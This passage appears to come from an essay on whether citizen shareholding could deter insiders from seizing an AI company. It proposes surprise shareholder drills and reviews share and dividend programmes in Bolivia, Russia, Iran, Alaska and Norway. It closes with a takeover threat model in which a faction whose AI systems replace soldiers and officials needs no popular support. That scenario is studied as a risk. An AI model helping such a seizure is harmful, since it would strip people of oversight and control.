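Companies could run timed drills in which an auditor, without warning, sends the twenty largest outside shareholders a fictional finding, such as evidence that the chief executive had private access to a model. Observers would record how long holders of a majority of the outside votes took to choose the same response, and how many shareholders thought no rule had been broken. The staged break-ins that Forethought recommends could show how quickly insiders would take control of the company's systems. If the shareholders needed three weeks and the insiders four days, adding more shareholders would not make them fast enough.

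The drills should include cases in which the chief executive is popular and his misconduct would raise the share price. Real examples of owners quickly stopping such a person would be better evidence than drills. The OpenAI staff acted fast to keep a leader they wanted, but nobody knows whether they would have acted as fast against him.

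## What happened where states gave citizens shares or dividends

No AI company has tested how its owners would respond to a seizure, but the governments of Bolivia, Russia, Iran and Alaska have given most of their citizens shares or dividends, in different ways. In all four places, officials or company managers later took back part of what people had received, or never really handed it over. Norway gave its citizens no personal claim on its oil fund, and the fund is intact.

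### Bolivia: the state took the shares and kept paying the pension

Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada became president of Bolivia in 1993 and set out to privatise six large state companies, which made up 12.5 per cent of the economy. Many Bolivians disliked the idea of selling oil, gas and railways to foreigners, so his government "capitalised" the companies instead. A foreign investor got half of a company by putting new money into it, and most of the other half went into a fund for everyone who was an adult at the end of 1995. Müller (2016), in *The political economy of universal pensions in Bolivia*, puts the fund's value at $2.6 billion in late 1997. That was about $330 for each Bolivian, or just over a third of average yearly income.

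Bolivia's government had first planned to give the shares to individuals. *The Deepening of Market Based Reform* (Brada, Graham and colleagues, 1997) explains that officials feared most people would sell immediately, as most poor Czechs had done with theirs. Two foreign-run pension companies therefore held the shares, and citizens could neither sell them nor vote with them. Under *Ley 1732*, the proceeds could pay only for funerals and a yearly pension called the Bonosol, which at first gave people over 65 about $248.

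The designers hoped the pension would give Bolivians a reason to support privatisation, but Brada and colleagues report that the programme was unpopular even in 1997, partly because few people understood it. Workers who could buy shares in their own companies were more enthusiastic. The main union confederation opposed the programme, yet more than 15,000 workers bought shares, including 95 per cent of the telephone company's workers.

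The pension ran short of money before anyone touched the shares. The government expected 295,000 people to claim it, but 364,261 did, so the pension companies had to borrow. The next president, Hugo Banzer, stopped the Bonosol in January 1998 and replaced it with a payment of $60 a year, which didn't begin until December 2000. Sánchez de Lozada promised to restore the larger pension and did so after returning to office in 2002.

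Dividends still did not cover the cost. In November 2003 the government ordered the pension companies to buy the fund's shares with workers' individual retirement savings. The companies and the savers resisted fiercely, and the government cancelled the order after about six weeks, by which time a twelfth of the shares had been transferred. The savers were defending money in their own accounts, whereas nobody had a personal account in the collective fund.

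#### The oil shares

In a July 2004 referendum, 67 per cent of Bolivian voters approved the state's recovery of "the Bolivians' shares" in the oil companies, according to the Government of Bolivia's *Decreto Supremo Nº 28711* (2006). Schmidt's model and that of Biais and Perotti predict that voters with enough shares will oppose the state taking them, but these voters had never held the shares themselves and expected the pension to continue.

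Evo Morales won the presidency in December 2005 and nationalised oil and gas on 1 May 2006. Two weeks later, a decree ordered Bolivia's pension companies to give their shares in three oil companies to YPFB, the state oil company. It gave the pension companies three working days to prepare the accounts and one more to transfer the shares. The pensions regulator would intervene in any company that refused. LatinFinance's *Bolivia Calls On Pension Funds To Hand Over Oil Shares* (2006) identifies the pension companies' owners as the Spanish bank BBVA and the Swiss insurer Zurich, so both had large businesses elsewhere to consider. YPFB paid nothing for the shares, which its president valued at about $700 million (Notife's *Bolivia*).

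The decree gave YPFB all the shareholder's powers but required it to pass the dividends to the old fund so that the Bonosol could continue. This arrangement broke down within about a year. By mid-2007 the fund had received $36 million, when it needed $100 million a year. One of the oil companies had decided to invest its profits instead of paying dividends, and the hydrocarbons minister wanted YPFB to keep its surplus. The pensioners had a legal claim to any dividends but no vote on whether the companies paid them.

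Morales then replaced the Bonosol with the Renta Dignidad, a pension funded mainly by a tax on oil and gas. Most recipients got 2,400 bolivianos a year instead of 1,800, and people qualified at 60 instead of 65. The number of recipients rose from about 493,000 to 753,000. Regions governed by the opposition held strikes and marches against the plan because regional governments would lose some of the tax money. Pensioners, peasants and trade unionists marched for it, and Morales joined one of the marches (Democracy Now!'s *Morales Leads March for Elderly Stipend* (2007)).

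Scholars differ on why the pension survived. Anria and Niedzwiecki (2016), in *Social Movements and Social Policy*, argue that movements allied with the government were critical to passing the law and could unite partly because the pension was for everyone. Müller gives more weight to Morales's own interests, since Morales could replace a rival's pension with a better one and take credit for it. In both accounts, Bolivians marched for the payment alongside the president who had taken the shares.

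The payment has lasted. Ribeiro finds that the right-wing government of Jeanine Áñez, which replaced Morales in 2019, did not try to dismantle it, and says that changing such programmes has become politically damaging. The payment's funding is less secure, because gas production has fallen as companies explored less.

Morales had a mandate from voters, and a later majority could have returned the shares, so this was a nationalisation rather than a capture. But a faction could copy the method by taking the shares and their voting rights, guaranteeing the payment to citizens, and then increasing it.

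### Russia: from vouchers to the break-up of Yukos

Between 1992 and 1994, the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of about $25 (The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*). People could exchange vouchers for shares, put them into an investment fund or sell them. The Los Angeles Times' *The Selling of the State* (1994) counts 148 million vouchers and 15,000 factories.

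Russian shares came with votes, so on paper Russians received more than Bolivians did. But in most companies, managers and workers could buy a majority of the shares cheaply before the public auction. The managers usually stayed in charge because workers depended on them for their jobs. Outsiders who exchanged their vouchers for shares were a minority from the first day.

*Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) called privatisation the country's most successful reform and noted that over 20 per cent of industrial workers were already in privatised firms. Black had also hoped that privatisation would revive the economy, but *Russian privatization and corporate governance*, which he co-wrote, is much more critical. It describes the voucher auctions as "moderately honest" but says they gave control to managers, who used it to enrich themselves. The two judgements partly concern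 different things, because a government can transfer thousands of companies quickly without protecting the new owners. Defenders of the programme reply that managers and workers would have blocked anything less generous to them.

Suppose a manager owns a tenth of an oil company and sells a barrel worth $15 to his own trading firm for $5. The trading firm gains $10, while his shares in the oil company lose only $1. He is $9 richer and the other shareholders are $9 poorer, though they all own as many shares as before. Self-dealing of this kind is the closest any of these countries came to a seizure by a company's own leaders, and scattered shareholders did little to stop it. Ten years after the vouchers expired, few Russians knew what had happened to their shares, according to The Irish Times.

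#### Loans for shares

The Russian state had kept large stakes in some of the most valuable companies. In late 1995 it was short of money and borrowed from Russian banks, putting up shares in about a dozen companies as security. The banks helped run the auctions that decided who would make the loans, and often won them. When the government did not repay, the banks sold the shares cheaply to firms connected to them.

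Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, gained control of the oil company Yukos in this way for roughly $300 million. By 2003 Yukos had a market value of more than $30 billion. Ordinary Russians lost no shares in these auctions, but they saw a few bankers get the best companies for very little, while their own vouchers had bought them almost nothing.

#### The taking of Yukos

Police arrested Khodorkovsky in October 2003, after he gave money to opposition parties. The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the state auctioned the company's main oil-producing subsidiary to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006 and ceased to exist in 2007. This is a clear example of officials taking a company by bending legal procedures, in this case audits, court rulings and an auction.

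Yukos also had many minority shareholders, in Russia and abroad, who had no part in Khodorkovsky's politics. They lost their investments too. Their votes were useless because the state, not the company's board, was taking the assets, and Russian courts sided with the tax authorities.

The former shareholders had more success in foreign courts. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay them about €1.9 billion, and an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the majority owners about $50 billion. Russia has refused to pay either sum. The rulings came almost ten years after Rosneft got the oil fields, too late for any court to restore the company.

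Few Russians protested on behalf of Yukos. The voucher programme had left most of them without shares in it, and they thought of it as the property of a billionaire who had acquired it unfairly. The national television channels, by then under state control, presented the case as one of tax evasion. If millions of households had still owned valuable Yukos shares, some might have objected.

### Iran: 49 million shareholders without control

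In 2006 Iran began allotting shares in state companies, known as "Justice Shares", to poorer households. Al-Monitor's *How Iran's 'justice shares' impede state divestment from the economy* (2019) reports more than 47 million holders, well over half the population. Accounts of the terms vary. Euromoney's *The role of 'Justice' shares* describes allotments of up to $2,200 per person, to be repaid over ten years, while Financial Tribune's *Trade in Justice Shares Revised Upwards* says that the poorest 60% of the population got them free.

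Holders of Iran's Justice Shares could not use their votes. The Iranian Privatization Organization's *By law on the Justice Shares distribution* lets provincial investment companies manage the shareholders' rights at company meetings. Al-Monitor reported that holders had received only meagre dividends and were still not direct shareholders after almost 12 years.

*What are Saham-e Edalat*, an article by Diligencia, a company that sells business information, concludes that the government kept de facto control of Iran's Justice Shares. ECGI's *Corporate governance in Iran* finds more generally that state and quasi-state bodies still control much of the economy indirectly. No official had to seize the shares, because the government had kept control of them when it gave citizens the income.

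In April 2020 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, approved a request to let people trade their Justice Shares. More than 49 million people held them by then, according to Mondo Visione's *Tehran Stock Exchange* (2020). Holders had one month to choose between owning the shares directly and leaving them with the provincial companies (bne IntelliNews' *Iran plans $19bn stock market boost with release of “Justice Shares”*). At first they could sell only 30 per cent of their shares, and later 60 per cent.

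TRENDS MENA's *Tehran to issue 20 million more Justice Shares* values the 49 companies in the programme at $21.8 billion, or about $445 per holder, a useful sum for a poor family. But the right to sell came from a ruler whom shareholders could not vote out, and those who sold gave up any influence the shares might later have brought them.

Iranians have taken great risks over other economic grievances. In November 2019 a sudden rise in fuel prices set off protests across the country, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. Everyone who bought petrol could see that the government had raised the price, whereas holders of Justice Shares could hardly tell how provincial companies had used their votes.

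### Alaska: a dividend that politicians were afraid to cut

Alaska pays its residents cash but gives them no shares. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The Alaska Supreme Court explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that politicians cannot spend the fund's principal without another amendment, but they can spend its investment income. The state paid its first dividend, $1,000 each, in 1982, after the United States Supreme Court rejected a plan to pay long-standing residents more.

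State law sets out a formula for the dividend:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the past five years and take 21 per cent, which is slightly more than one average year's income.
2. Set aside half of that amount for dividends.
3. Divide it by the number of eligible residents.

For example, if the fund earned $13 billion over five years, about $1.37 billion would go to dividends, or about $2,000 for each of 680,000 recipients.

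#### The vote of 1999

By 1999 the state wanted to use some of the fund's income to balance its budget. The Alaska Legislature's *CSHB 1001(FIN)* set an advisory vote for 14 September. The plan before voters guaranteed a dividend of at least $1,700 in 1999 and 2000, falling to about $1,340 afterwards. The governor, a Democrat, and most members of the Republican-controlled legislature supported it (Reuters' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*). Several former governors and the business community also supported it (Elton 1999, *Strange bedfellows start campaigning on advisory vote*).

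Alaskans rejected the plan by 83 per cent to 17 (153,996 votes to 30,994, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*). They may have been protecting their incomes more than the fund. Alaska had no state income tax, and the plan ruled one out. A $400 dividend cut takes 2 per cent of a $20,000 income but only 0.2 per cent of a $200,000 income, so poorer residents had good reason to prefer almost any tax to the cut.

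The vote was not binding, but no governor cut the dividend for the next 17 years. According to *Establishment of the Alaska Permanent Fund*, politicians in every party considered it "political suicide" to threaten the payment. Alaska offers the best evidence among these cases that a stake can deter people in power, because officials wanted the money, could foresee how recipients would react, and left the dividend alone.

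Some Alaskans are more critical. The journalist Dermot Cole wrote that the 1999 vote solved nothing because the state still had to balance its budget. Persily, in *Advice to Gov. Mike Dunleavy*, compares asking voters about the dividend to asking 12-year-olds whether they want more candy or more homework. If they are right, people who receive a dividend will defend it even when doing so worsens the state's finances.

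#### The cut of 2016

Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and Alaska soon had a deficit of billions of dollars. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, reducing it from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. Each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,000, so a family of four lost nearly $4,000. Walker called it "by far" his most difficult decision as governor, and said it was necessary to preserve future dividends (Associated Press (2017)). The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters majority, but it never held a vote.

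State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature pay the dividend automatically, without a yearly budget decision that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court held that the amendment reserves the money that goes into the fund but not the income that comes out, so the legislature must approve the dividend each year, like other spending. The court was independent of the governor, but the constitution contained no right to the dividend for it to enforce.

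Walker dropped his re-election campaign in October 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend. But the Alaska House voted 21 to 15 in June 2019 against paying the $3,000 the formula required (Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska House votes down $3,000 Permanent Fund dividend as capital budget debate* (2019)). The legislature had limited how much the state could take from the fund each year, so a larger dividend left less for schools and other services. Legislators have since set the dividend in yearly budget fights, and in 2025 it was $1,000.

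The formula had made it obvious when politicians were breaking the rule. After Walker ignored it and the court upheld his veto, Alaskans no longer agreed on the right amount. Some wanted the full formula payment, while others wanted a smaller one and better-funded schools. This fits well with Weingast's argument that people coordinate their resistance only if they recognise the same act as a violation. Recipients helped end one governor's career but could not restore the rule.

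The fund's principal has fared much better than the dividend. The constitution protected the principal, while only an ordinary law set the dividend. The same voters, politicians and courts dealt with both, so this comparison is more informative than most comparisons between countries.

### Norway: strong rules and no personal claim

Norway's parliament created an oil fund in 1990, and the state made its first deposit in 1996. The central bank manages the fund for the finance ministry and votes the fund's shares. The fund helps pay for public services, and citizens get no dividend.

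Money can leave the fund only if parliament votes to transfer it to the state budget. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline that limits what they spend from the fund, over time, to its expected return after inflation. They can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. The guideline began at 4 per cent of the fund a year and has been 3 per cent since 2017. It is a political agreement that most parties accept, and a majority in parliament could abandon it.

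The right-wing Progress Party had campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money, yet it held the finance ministry in 2017, when the government lowered the guideline to 3 per cent. Norway's restraint therefore does not depend on keeping the rule's opponents out of office. Voters and journalists can easily see how much oil money goes into each budget, which helps maintain that restraint.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad, and it may own no more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in a listed company. A prime minister who gained control of it could spend a great deal of money but could not use the fund to take over Norwegian companies. A public fund that owned half of every large American AI company would give its managers much more power.

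Norway's public fund has survived without sending citizens cheques that would remind them it exists. However, Norway's institutions were already strong before it found oil. No faction has tried to seize the fund, so we don't know how hard Norwegians would fight for it.

### Which features went with protection

| Place | What people received | Who cast the votes | What others took | Who resisted | Result |
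|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | A yearly pension from dividends | Two pension companies | The elected government took the oil shares | People marched for the pension | The state kept the shares and raised the pension |
| Russia | Vouchers for shares | Mostly managers | Managers diverted profits, and officials broke up Yukos | Yukos shareholders, mainly in foreign courts | Shareholders lost, and Russia refused to pay them |
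| Iran | Shares with small dividends | Provincial investment companies | The government kept control from the start | Holders had no direct vote | Holders gained a limited right to sell in 2020 |
| Alaska | A yearly cash dividend | The fund's managers | The governor halved the 2016 dividend | Voters, and three politicians who sued | The fund survived, with smaller dividends |
| Norway | Public services | The central bank | Nothing comparable | Parties have kept the spending rule | The fund survived |

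People tended to defend **visible, regular payments**. Alaskans and Bolivians received money every year and noticed when a government threatened it. But the payment did not lead Bolivians to defend the shares that funded it.

**Voting rights** have hardly been tested. In these places, ordinary citizens never both held most of a large company's votes and cast those votes themselves. Russians came closest, but managers outvoted them. Their experience suggests that a minority of votes may give citizens little protection, but it doesn't show whether citizens with a majority, who could have dismissed the managers, would have protected themselves.

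Courts protected people only where the law gave them a claim and the government obeyed the ruling. Alaska's government obeyed its courts, but residents had no constitutional right to the dividend. Yukos shareholders won their cases, and Russia ignored the judgments. An AI fund would need both a right that people can enforce in court and officials who would carry out a judgment against the head of government.

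**A free press** let people in Alaska and Norway easily learn what their governments were doing with the money. Bolivia's newspapers reported the unpaid dividends almost daily in early 2007, months before Morales found new funding. Russians heard about Yukos largely from state-controlled television, and Iran's government censors its press. But Alaska and Norway also have independent courts and competitive elections, so we cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the press.

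Five cases are too few to separate these influences. Four features that a country either has or lacks can combine in 16 ways, and five cases cover at most five. The countries also differ in wealth, history and dependence on oil. Choosing well-known disputes also biases the sample, because successful deterrence leaves little record. Other governments may have considered taking citizens' shares and quietly decided against it.

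Most of the people who took shares or dividends were already in power. Morales had won an election, Walker used his constitutional veto, and Russian officials controlled the tax service and the courts. A chief executive trying to capture an AI company would start with less legal authority, but he could act in secret and would not need to win a referendum. He would be more like the Russian managers than like any of the politicians.

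None of these cases involved AI, and every government in them depended on large numbers of people. Morales needed votes in Congress and thousands of supporters in the streets to pass his pension law, so he had a reason to share the gas revenue with them. A faction whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials might take the shares in the same way and see no need to raise the pension.
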